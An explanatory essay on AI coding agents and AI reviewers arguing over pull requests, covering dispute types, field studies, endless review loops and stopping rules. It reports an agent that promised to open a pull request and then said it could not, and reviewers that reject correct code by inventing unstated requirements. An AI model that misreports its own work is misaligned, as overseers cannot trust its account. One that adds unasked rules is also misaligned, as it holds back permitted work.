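# Can AI coding agents and AI reviewers argue productively about engineering priorities?

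## What do AI coding agents and AI reviewers disagree about?

In AI code review between agents, one AI system writes a change to a program and another inspects it before it becomes part of the product. Both systems are large language models with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The main reason for using a second agent is that coding agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that an automated reviewer inspects every proposed change at OpenAI. The agents' disagreements range from questions of fact, such as whether the code charges a customer twice, to questions on which two good engineers could disagree.

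AI coding agents and AI reviewers disagree in pull requests. A developer or an agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request to ask for permission to merge the edits into the shared code. The pull request is a page on a site such as GitHub that shows the edited lines. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers approve the change, reject it, or ask for revisions, which the author adds to the same branch for them to review again.

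Software also restricts what can be merged. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A merge gate is the set of conditions that the hosting site requires for a merge, typically passing tests and some number of approvals. A review comment alone is not one of these conditions, however alarming its wording. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer as an additional reviewer and leaves hard enforcement to tests, required approvals and branch protections (site settings that restrict changes to the shared code).

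The author agent writes the change and answers comments on it. The reviewer agent inspects the change and reports problems, each of which counts as one finding. Codex (from OpenAI), Devin (from Cognition) and Claude Code (from Anthropic) write code, while CodeRabbit is a dedicated reviewer. Some products do both, and Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex uses the same underlying model to write and to review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call AI review of AI-written code "closed-loop AI review", but caution that people may also have reviewed the same pull requests in ways their data doesn't show.

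### One review, from draft to merge

The details vary by product, but a typical loop runs like this:

1. The author agent receives a task, edits the code on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request.
2. The new pull request triggers the reviewer agent. In the set-up from OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, the reviewer has to return each finding as a structured record, with a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a priority from 0 to 3. It also returns one verdict on the whole change: "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect".
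3. The author agent edits the code in response, or replies that a finding is wrong, or leaves it for later.
4. Each new edit restarts the tests and the reviewer, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. Once no blocking finding remains and the gate's conditions hold, someone or something merges the change.

Products differ most at step 3. Codex on GitHub waits for a comment asking it to fix an issue. Devin can start by itself. *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026), Cognition's account of its own product, describes Devin as fixing whatever any automated reviewer reports, with no step at which it may decline. In the open-source tool anywhere-agents, Claude writes and Codex reviews, and the tool verifies certain factual claims in the review before Claude applies any fixes. Cognition hands the finished pull request to a person, who keeps the decisions about architecture and product direction, whereas the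 anywhere-agents loop runs through to the merge.

Priority labels tell the author what to fix first. The common scale runs from P0 to P3, which a description of Codex's review mode hosted on Mintlify defines as "drop everything to fix", urgent, normal and nice to have. The scale is imprecise. The same page defines P1 as work for the next cycle, but its sample P1 finding, a database vulnerability, "must be addressed before merging". Project rules can also change a label. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* suggests a rule that treats typos in documentation as P1, and a sample rule elsewhere in OpenAI's documentation makes typos P0. Codex posts only P0 and P1 findings on GitHub, so a problem graded P2 never reaches the author.

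### A payment call with retries

Suppose a shop's code calls a payment provider and shows the customer an error whenever the network fails. Someone asks an author agent to make the call retry automatically. The agent wraps the call in a loop of up to three attempts, applies this everywhere the shop takes money, and adds a test in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. The change comes to 300 lines and every test passes. The reviewer agent then posts four findings:

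- A retry could charge the customer twice.
- The call has no timeout, a limit on how long the program waits for an answer.
- The variable that counts attempts has the uninformative name `n2`.
- The payment code repeats itself and needs refactoring (reorganising without a change in behaviour), which would double the size of the change.

A passing test suite can hide a defect like the double charge. A connection can break before the request reaches the provider, or after the provider has taken the money but before its answer gets back. The shop's program sees the same error in both cases. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* calls this an ambiguous failure, and the remedy is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the program sends a key with each request, and the provider's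 server saves the first result under that key. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the saved result without charging again.

### Four kinds of dispute

**The agents may disagree about whether the defect exists.** The author agent might reply that a shared payment module already attaches a key, so the retry is safe. A test can settle this by using a simulated provider that records the charge, drops the connection, waits for the retry and counts the charges. If it counts two, the defect is real, and if it counts one, the reviewer's finding is false. The author's original test could not have settled this because its simulated failure came before any money moved. The test also has to cover the repair. If the author agent generates a new key for each attempt, the double charge will come back. If it reuses the key, Stripe will return any server error it has saved on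 every later attempt, so the retry will help with broken connections but not with those errors.

Tests are limited here because somebody must have thought of the case and have access to the systems involved. Srikanth gives the example of a one-line cleanup that renames a notification. The code still compiles, but programs elsewhere that listen for the old name stop receiving it. Tests that cover only the renamed code would pass.

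**The agents may disagree about how serious a problem is.** Both may accept that the timeout is missing and still grade it differently. A test can establish that the call hangs when the provider goes silent, and traffic records can indicate how often that happens, but neither settles when a hang should block a release. Detecting a defect is separate from judging its seriousness, and a reviewer may name a defect yet still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. The Haiku model at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The study did not determine whether the model graded the defects as minor or failed to connect its comments to its verdict.

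Coding agents and reviewers can also disagree about **whether a fix belongs in the current change**. The refactoring may be a good idea and still belong in another pull request. According to Mintlify, Codex's review guidelines exclude problems that the current change did not introduce. That would seem to exclude the missing timeout too, if the old code never had one. But a call that stalls without failing never triggers a retry, so the new retry feature needs a timeout to handle stalled calls. Scope disputes are often like this, so I don't expect a clear line between old problems and new ones.

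In the same experiment, most false alarms were about behaviour that is also present in the project's official fix. The raters who judged whether findings went beyond the task's objective at first agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A size rule can settle part of the disagreement mechanically. OpenAI's *code-review-change-size*, a rule file for the Codex project, caps most changes at 800 lines and complex logic at 500, and calls for splitting larger changes into stages. The payment change and its refactoring total 600 lines, which would exceed the limit for complex logic. That is a reason to split the work, but it doesn't settle whether the refactoring is worth doing.

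**Which goal should win.** Once the agents agree to add a timeout, they have to choose its length. A two-second timeout spares customers a long wait but cuts off some payments that would have gone through, while a thirty-second timeout saves more of those payments but makes some customers wait longer. A test can measure both effects, but the project still has to decide how many lost payments a shorter wait is worth. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives correctness against efficiency as a standard example of such a trade-off. The variable name involves a smaller trade-off, between clarity and the bother of another edit, and on most projects a P3 label would end the discussion.

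Human developers' responses to AI reviewers give a rough idea of how common each kind of dispute is. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, sorted 17,500 CodeRabbit comments that developers had rejected between September 2023 and September 2025. If their categories are matched to the four disputes, 48% of the rejections concerned existence (43.3% false positives and 4.7% problems that someone had already dealt with), 10% concerned scope, and 42% concerned goals or taste (23.7% deliberate trade-offs and 18.3% personal preference). In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling and the developer answered that the prototype was not meant to have any. The study had no category for seriousness, so comments that developers found true but trivial would have been counted under the other disputes.

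Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, sorted 470 unresolved discussions of comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex and found a different order, with 112 involving an intentional design decision and only 67 an incorrect suggestion. Another 25 were deferrals, and 11 were dismissals of the comment as low-value. However, the design category includes 37 cases in which the reviewer had flagged behaviour that the developer wanted. If those are counted as disputes about whether a problem exists, the order reverses, with 104 such disputes and 75 about design. The shares are approximate because the line between "this is not a bug" and "this is what we chose" is unclear.

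Both studies looked at people's replies, and an author agent may well object to different things, or object less. Lin and colleagues also had to leave out the roughly nine in ten comments that nobody answered. Still, among the rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share that clashed with the developers' intentions or practices rose by about the same amount. If that continues, a larger proportion of disputes will be ones that no test can settle as reviewers improve.

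### Review, debate and negotiation

Review differs from multi-agent debate, in which several model instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debaters all have the same role and produce an answer, whereas in review one agent criticises what the other has written, and the result is code that either can run. Cai and colleagues found that this kind of division of labour, which they call role-based cooperation, was the most common of 16 design patterns in 106 papers on multi-agent systems for software work.

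In a negotiation, agents have different goals, as a buyer and a seller do, and a compromise between them is a good result. An author agent and a reviewer agent nominally serve the same project. Compromising over the double charge would be absurd, because the code either takes the money twice or it doesn't. A compromise over the refactoring or the length of the timeout can be sensible, provided that it serves the project and isn't just a way to end the exchange.

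### What makes an exchange productive

Agreement is a poor measure of success, since two agents can agree on a mistake. Six criteria allow an outsider to check the result:

- Real defects get fixed. An evaluator can plant known defects, or run tests on the final code that neither agent has seen.
- Correct code survives. This needs trials on code that is right to begin with. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes how models reject such code by adding requirements that nobody stated or by making too much of extreme cases.
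- False findings get dropped, without an edit to satisfy them.
- The change keeps to its task, which a comparison of the final edits with the original request can show.
- The exchange ends, and the record shows whether the agents settled the dispute or merely ran out of rounds.
- The benefit justifies the cost in computing, delay and human attention.

No single criterion is enough. An author agent that accepts every finding will do well on the first but badly on the second and third, and one that rejects every finding will do the reverse.

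For the cost of a single finding, Trębacz and colleagues offer a formula. A reviewer should favour findings with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the double-charge finding has an 80% chance of being right and would save 40 hours of refunds and complaints. Checking it takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes two more. Its value is (0.8 × 40) − 1 − (0.2 × 2), or 30.6 hours. Now suppose the finding about `n2` is 95% likely to be right but would save only six minutes, takes six minutes to check, and wastes another 30 if wrong. Its value is (0.95 × 6) − 6 − (0.05 × 30), a loss of 1.8 minutes.

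The formula is based on a person checking the findings. If an author agent does this instead, checking takes less effort, so it is worth raising more findings. But false alarms may do more harm, because an agent that acts on one can break a working payment call, whereas a person who recognises one loses only a few minutes.

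## How much code do AI agents already review for one another, and with what result?

AI agents review a lot of public code for one another, but only a small share of what they write. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests in GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The reviewer was the same product as the author on 208,145 of the reviewed pull requests and a different product on 45,269, including 4,773 that had both kinds of review.

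GitHub does not record whether a model wrote a change, so the count relies on traces that agents leave. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, Cursor and Codex insert links to their own websites, and Devin and CodeRabbit post from accounts that their makers control. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb started with 4,563,819 candidates and set aside 38% of them, nearly always because the only clue was the branch name, which a user can choose freely. Some of those were probably agent-written. Agents also don't always leave a signature, and some ways of merging delete it, so 248,641 is a minimum. The 8.8% could be too high or too low, because an agent-written pull request with no signature is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

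Almost none of this activity existed before 2025. The records contain 57 cross-product and 40 same-product cases from the first quarter of that year, and 25,492 cross-product and 57,080 same-product cases from the third. Many coding agents only came out in early 2025, which explains part of the rise.

Copilot reviewed 166,442 pull requests that it had also written, two thirds of all the AI-reviewed pull requests in the data, so a change to its default settings could substantially change the overall figure. Codex wrote 70% of the pull requests that a different product reviewed, and the most common pairing was Codex as author with Copilot as reviewer. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Jules almost always had their work reviewed by other products. But two products may run the same model, and one product may run several, so these figures don't show how often a model reviews its own work.

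The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the coding agent and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. Most of that difference probably comes from Copilot, which took a median of 17.7 minutes and did most of the same-product reviewing. About two thirds of the same-product reviews also lacked usable timestamps.

The comment counts show no sign that products review their own code more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, and Codex showed almost none. But a minority of pull requests with very many comments produced these averages, and the products' own pull requests may have differed from the others in size or difficulty.

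The issues a reviewer raises also vary with the agent that wrote the code. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as refactoring suggestions, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Refactoring often causes disputes about scope, so some pairs of coding agent and reviewer may have more to argue about than others. The difference could equally come from the kind of work people give each agent.

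### Who else looks at the code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so a person may also have read any of these pull requests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted both AI and human reviewers in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They used the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the public AIDev dataset that came from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 22.7%, people alone reviewed 3.9%, and both reviewed 12.0%.

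That means AI reviewed about 35% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, four times the rate Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found across public GitHub. Popular projects probably install review tools more often, and the two teams also identified agents differently. I wouldn't treat either figure as the rate for software in general.

"No recorded review" also doesn't show whether maintainers read a change, since they can read and merge it without writing anything. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined the same 33,596 pull requests and found no review comments on 90.6% of them. Neither study explains why this share is so much higher than Duma's 61.4%. Rahman and colleagues found no comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests, yet projects merged about 83% of all Codex pull requests, averaged across types of task. Maintainers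 therefore accepted thousands of changes without writing a review comment, whether or not they had read them.

Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written with human-written pull requests in the same projects. People visibly took part at almost the same rate in both, 30.1% against 30.8%. But 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed style check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Most of the other human comments fell into a category called "human review", which includes "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism.

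The evidence for private companies comes from a LeadDev survey, which Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. The survey drew responses from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that demand for review exceeds what the available people can handle.

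The 47% is the share of respondents whose organisations follow the practice, perhaps on only a few changes, so it isn't comparable with the 8.8% of pull requests on GitHub. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

### What happens to the comments

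Developers ignore or reject most of the code that AI reviewers suggest. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They counted a reviewer's suggested code as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the project merged the result. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones.

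*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found a similar gap among AI reviewers that run on GitHub's automation service. Valid human comments led to code changes 60% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

Not all of the five in six AI suggestions that went unadopted were mistaken. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem another way, so the finding was useful even though the suggested code was not. A further 16.4% were unnecessary or addressed something the code already handled, and 10.2% conflicted with a developer's preference. In 11.2% of cases, someone claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers could find no matching edit, which suggests that a reply of "fixed" is weak evidence even when people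 are involved.

Part of the gap may also come from when each kind of reviewer proposes code. AI agents did so in 56.6% of the conversations they opened, and people did in 20.8%. If people wait until they are confident of a fix, that alone would raise their adoption rate. People also know things about the project that an AI reviewer may not. Human suggestions that shared such knowledge, for example that a class had been renamed, had the highest adoption rate of any type, at 75.8%.

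Cynthia and colleagues reported much higher success rates for AI comments, with developers resolving 72.9% of Copilot's, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The rates are higher largely because they counted a comment as resolved when a project member marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub, which takes one click and doesn't require any change to the code. This measure also misses some accepted comments. In their sample of 470 discussions not marked as resolved, developers had accepted the comment in 114.

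| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code resembles the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | The comment led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool | 60% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A project member marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, by tool | Not measured |

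Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of AI comments that included ready-to-apply code and 64.6% of those that didn't. Relevance and clarity, as scored by a language model, made very little difference. Even with all of these features, their statistical model predicted whether developers would act on a comment only slightly better than chance (0.58, where 0.5 is guessing), so the outcome must depend mostly on things outside the comment, perhaps the project or who is reading.

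In Zhong's data, adopted AI suggestions also added slightly more code than human ones, an average of 0.24 lines each compared with 0.09. Measures of complexity rose after AI suggestions but fell after human ones. These changes are tiny per suggestion, but they could add up in a loop that applies every suggestion automatically, although nobody in this study was running one.

A larger problem is that these data mostly record how people respond to AI reviewers. In Zhong's data, 154,469 of the 155,397 conversations that an AI reviewer opened were about human-written code. An agent that wrote the code might adopt far more of the reviewer's suggestions than people do. Cognition describes Devin as fixing whatever an automated reviewer reports, which would push the adoption rate towards 100% whether or not the suggestions were good.

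### Merge rates and delays

Pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers are less likely to be merged than those with comments only from people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared 281 AI-only and 1,176 human-only pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Projects merged 45.2% of the AI-only group and 68.4% of the human-only group. They closed 34.9% and 21.6%, respectively, without merging, and left the rest open.

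Chowdhury and colleagues attribute much of this to noise. They searched the comments for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance, and calculated the share of comments on each pull request that mentioned one. The share was 30% or less in 60.2% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging. But they did not calculate it for the 127 that projects merged. If the comments on those were equally noisy, noise can't explain why the others weren't merged.

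A simpler explanation is that a pull request with only AI comments may be one that no maintainer cared about. An automated reviewer comments on whatever arrives, while a maintainer tends to comment on changes the project might want. Some of the "review agents" in the sample were also security scanners. The most common among the closed pull requests was GitHub Advanced Security, which is a poor test of how well a general reviewer argues.

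Rahman and colleagues' figures give another reason not to judge review by merge rates, since doing so would wrongly imply that code improves when it is reviewed less. Copilot's pull requests attracted the most comments, about 2.6 each from people and automated accounts combined, and had the lowest average acceptance rate, 45%. Codex's attracted almost no comments and had the highest acceptance rate.

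In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the number and quality of comments. They took 7,416 comments by 29 automated reviewers on 4,532 agent-written pull requests, again from AIDev, and had GPT-5.1 score each comment from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.9 for relevance (whether the comment bears on the change), 7.0 for clarity and 8.7 for conciseness. The scores closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 200. None of the three measures whether a comment is correct.

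Pull requests with more automated comments took longer to merge, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (0 means no consistent trend, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). Comments were also less relevant on average when there were more of them (−0.20). Fatima and colleagues conclude that the volume of comments "consistently delays" completion and recommend that reviewers comment less.

The advice may be sound, but the correlations don't establish it. Squaring a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.04, so the ranking by number of comments accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other ranking. The size or risk of a change could explain the correlation, since a large or risky change gives a reviewer more to comment on and would take longer to merge anyway. The delay could also cause the comments, because many reviewers run again after every edit, so a pull request that stays open longer collects more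 of them. Relevance could fall simply because a reviewer that reports the main problem first has only lesser ones left. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly capping the number of comments on otherwise similar changes.

The studies by Duma, Rahman, Chowdhury and Fatima all use the AIDev dataset, which includes pull requests only up to August 2025. Where their findings agree, they may reflect only the habits of the same projects and the same few products, most of which have since changed their models.

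### From an objection to its outcome

A merge shows that a project accepted a change, but it is weak evidence that the code works. If the retry code that charges a customer twice passes review, every merge rate above counts it as a success, while a correct change that the project no longer wants counts as a failure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveys several of these studies, likewise argues that merging alone cannot explain how review of agent-written code works, and that the exchange between people and agents also matters.

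Very little of the field data covers exchanges between two agents. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent was on both sides. Between 85% and 87% of all conversations opened by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. At that rate, only about 120 to 140 of the 928 would have received a reply. Author agents may well have responded by editing the code instead, since 30.9% of the 928 led directly to a related change. But an edit without a reply doesn't show whether the agent checked the finding or accepted it without checking.

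In one longer conversation in Zhong's data, which ran to 16 turns, a person asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request, an ordinary scope dispute. The agent agreed at once and said it would create the pull request. When the person asked where it was, the agent answered that it could not create pull requests. A count of replies or agreements would miss this failure, and a reviewer agent that took the first answer at face value would have recorded the dispute as settled.

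Researchers would have to follow each finding through the author's reply, the evidence for it and the final code, then check whether the code later failed, to find out whether agents argue productively. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose something close to this, in which people rate a sample of comments and researchers link them to later edits, test results and reversals. Controlled experiments avoid part of the problem by using code with known defects. Companies could use their own records to study the rest, but only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that escape into production.

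## Why do some exchanges between agents never settle?

Exchanges between an author agent and a reviewer agent can go on indefinitely when the author acts on every comment and nothing stops the reviewer from making more. The fullest account comes from a team at OpenAI that handed almost all of its code review to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers.

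The team passed review to agents because human time was its scarcest resource. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for further reviews, answers their comments and repeats this until all the reviewer agents approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own pull requests. In an April 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after the merge and that a person still has to approve a brief test of the app before each release.

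The interview also covers a problem the article leaves out. The team had instructed the author agent to at least acknowledge and respond to every review comment. Lopopolo said the author agent was at first "willing to be bullied" by the reviewer, and some exchanges did not converge. He didn't say how many, or how long they ran.

### How the comments multiply

Lopopolo's explanation is that coding agents tend to follow instructions. A review comment looks much like an instruction, so an author agent will treat it as one unless its prompt says that it may decline. Human colleagues usually understand that some comments can wait. Lopopolo said that he sometimes leaves a comment that would double the size of a change, but means it as a note for the backlog (the list of work for later). The comment about refactoring payments is of this kind.

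Every edit also gives the reviewer new code to criticise. Suppose the author agent in the payment example adds the missing timeout as a setting that the shop can change. The reviewer asks what happens if someone sets it to zero, so the author adds a check for valid values. The reviewer then asks for tests of the check and a clearer error message. The requests are all reasonable, but they have less and less to do with whether the shop charges its customers correctly.

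The reviewer has no reason to stop, because its task is to find problems and it faces no penalty for adding another comment. If it also starts each round without a record of the last one, a dispute about goals can repeat indefinitely. For example, the reviewer might complain about lost payments when the timeout is two seconds, then about slow pages when the coding agent raises it to thirty.

A small increase in the number of new findings per fix can turn a long exchange into an endless one. As a rough calculation, suppose a review starts with four findings and each fix prompts an average of *r* new ones. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total is 4 / (1 − *r*), which is eight findings when *r* is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

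*Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, a developer's account of a home-made system, describes what the developer called an "infinite loop death spiral" on large pull requests. The reviewer kept requesting changes, and the worker agent kept making them. The code drifted away from the pull request's written description, which the reviewer took seriously, so the fixes gave it new reasons to object. Approvals also fell by about half after the developer switched some of the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. The account doesn't establish whether Opus 5 raised more trivial objections or caught more real defects, but a better model evidently doesn't guarantee quicker agreement.

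Text can grow in the same way outside programming. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), one agent answered questions and another criticised the answers. One yes-or-no question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The answer grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds. Its quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.62 in the second round and was back at 0.62 in the fourth.

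### OpenAI's repair

The OpenAI team changed the instructions of both agents. It told the reviewer to lean towards merging and to leave out findings below a certain priority. It told the author agent that it could defer findings or push back against them.

The changes reinforce each other. If each fix prompts 1.2 new findings on average, the exchange has no expected end. If the reviewer withholds half of its findings, the four initial findings become two, *r* falls to 0.6, and the expected total is five. If the author also declines a third of the findings it receives, *r* falls to 0.4 and the total to about three. But the calculation leaves out whether the findings are true. If the reviewer withholds the one about the double charge, the exchange ends sooner but the shop still charges people twice. The reviewer also has to accept refusals, because repeating a declined finding in the next round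 reopens the dispute.

The priority cut-off was vague. Lopopolo said the reviewer was not to raise anything "greater than a P two", which presumably refers to the number, so that only P3 findings are left out. The reviewer had a framework for scoring its findings, with P0 reserved for changes that would wreck the codebase, but he admitted that the team "didn't really define P two". The missing timeout could plausibly be rated P2 in one review and P3 in another, and the author would hear about it only in the first. An instruction to lean towards merging also gives the reviewer a reason to choose the milder label.

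All of this is a company's account of its own product, and the team did not keep the old instructions on some pull requests for comparison. During the project, it changed both agents' instructions, moved through several generations of models and rebuilt its tools. Any of these changes may have led the exchanges to start converging. Lopopolo gives no figures on whether more defects got through afterwards.

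The project could also tolerate missed defects better than most, because it was new code for an internal product and a person checked it before release. The team kept few merge gates. Lopopolo reasons that when agents produce changes this quickly, corrections are quick to make and waiting holds up work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes take longer to produce, and that nobody should assume the set-up will work elsewhere without similar investment. A shop that takes payments has another reason for caution, since correcting the code later doesn't refund customers who were wrongly charged.

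Some of the work may have moved from review to later cleanup. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code, until they automated much of that work. Lopopolo blames the poor code on Codex copying whatever patterns it finds in the repository, and it is unclear how much of that code a stricter reviewer would have caught.

The team also prevented some disputes by writing rules down. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo could ask Codex to add the timeout and update the project's reliability documentation to require one on every network call. The author and the reviewer can both consult that documentation, so they no longer have to argue about whether a call needs a timeout. One of the interviewers objected that a permanent rule may overlook exceptions nobody had thought of.

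### Round limits and referral

Limiting the number of rounds is the simplest way to guarantee that an exchange ends. AgentArmy's *Autonomous PR Review Loop* documents a system in which Claude fixes the problems reported by three reviewers, Gemini Code Assist, Copilot and Codex. If any reviewer still has open comments after three rounds, the system stops and opens an issue for a person to decide. Projects can change the limit.

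A pull request is more likely to hit the limit when more reviewers have to be satisfied. Suppose the limit is three rounds and each reviewer has a 70% chance of having no complaints in any given round. With one reviewer, about 3% of pull requests would reach the limit without approval (0.3³). With three independent reviewers, the chance that all are satisfied in the same round is only 34% (0.7³), so 28% of pull requests would reach the limit without approval. Real reviewers notice some of the same problems, so the true difference is probably smaller.

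AgentArmy's larger risk is that it can misjudge whether a comment has been dealt with. It counts a comment as resolved once GitHub marks it as outdated, which happens when the line it refers to changes. If the double-charge comment is attached to a line that contains `n2`, renaming that variable would close the comment without fixing the double charge. If the finding is false and Claude rightly leaves the line alone, the comment stays open however good Claude's reply is, and the dispute can end only when it reaches a person, even though a pointless edit to the line would have closed the comment.

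Two other features reduce the danger. At least one reviewer has to look at the latest version before the loop can end, so it may report a surviving defect again. The label "done" also means only that no feedback is outstanding, and merging is a separate decision. But that separation offers little protection on projects that merge automatically.

A system can also refer a dispute to a person as soon as a round fails, without waiting for a limit. In the home-made system described in *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, the developer got a message whenever the worker found nothing to act on. This catches a stalemate early, but it also interrupts the developer for every false finding that the worker can't turn into an edit, and the developer wanted fewer interruptions.

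OpenAI's team built a harsher version into Symphony, its system for coordinating agents. When a pull request reaches a person, that person judges only whether it can be merged. If not, Symphony throws away the branch and the pull request, and an agent starts over. This ends a circular argument, but a new attempt with the same instructions could easily run into the same dispute, so the team tries to find and fix what went wrong before an agent tries again.

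### A duty to give evidence

The reviewer in the home-made system sees only the edited lines as text. It can't open other files or run commands, because a malicious pull request might trick it into doing harm. As a result, it raised every concern it couldn't rule out. The worker could open the files, but it either tried to fix something anyway or gave up. The developer eventually let the worker refuse if it gave evidence.

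The new prompt tells the worker that the reviewer saw only the edited lines. The worker may dismiss, fix or refer each finding separately, but before dismissing one, it must check the claim and state what the check showed. Replying that it couldn't confirm the concern is not enough for a dismissal. To dismiss the finding in the payment example, the worker would have to open the shared payment module and point to the code that attaches the key.

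The developer reports, without giving numbers, that exchanges are now more likely to end in approval. However, the reviewer can't open the shared payment module either, so it can't tell when the worker is confident but wrong. Many of the developer's projects merge code automatically after an approval. The prompt warns the worker that a person may read a dismissal and disagree with it, but in those projects a person may never read it. A rule like this protects the code only if someone or something with access to the evidence checks it.

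### Stopping when the text stops changing

Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticised and scored answers to 60 questions that required facts from more than one document. Shrivastava generated six rounds for every question and then worked out where each rule would have stopped.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Text processed, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
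|---|---|---|---|
| Always run six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | Same | None |
| Stop when drafts barely change | 3.9 | 38% less | −0.004 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | 53% less | +0.001 |
| Always run one round | 1.0 | 86% less | +0.030 |
| Pick the best-scoring round afterwards | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

Stopping only when the critic approved saved no rounds, because the exchanges ran to the limit anyway. Stopping after one round, after three, or when the drafts settled made no statistically clear difference to quality, so the later rounds used considerable resources for little improvement.

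The best-scoring draft was often not the last one, so a loop that always keeps its latest version may discard a better one. But some of the 0.115 gain is noise, because the highest of six noisy scores will look good even if all six drafts are equally good. The experiment also used short answers and a weak model, so it can't show how many rounds of code review are worthwhile.

Shrivastava's program stops after two small changes in a row between drafts. It measures each change by converting the drafts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. This stopping rule would be risky for code. Moving the line that creates the payment key from inside the retry loop to just above it hardly alters the text, but it determines whether a retry can charge the customer twice.

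*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews proposals for telescope time, stops early only if both the text and the reviewer's score have stalled. Its developers had seen the writing agent respond to criticism with near-duplicate drafts while the reviewer repeated much the same comments. For code, a test result would be a better second signal for when to stop than a reviewer's score, at least in disputes that a test can settle.

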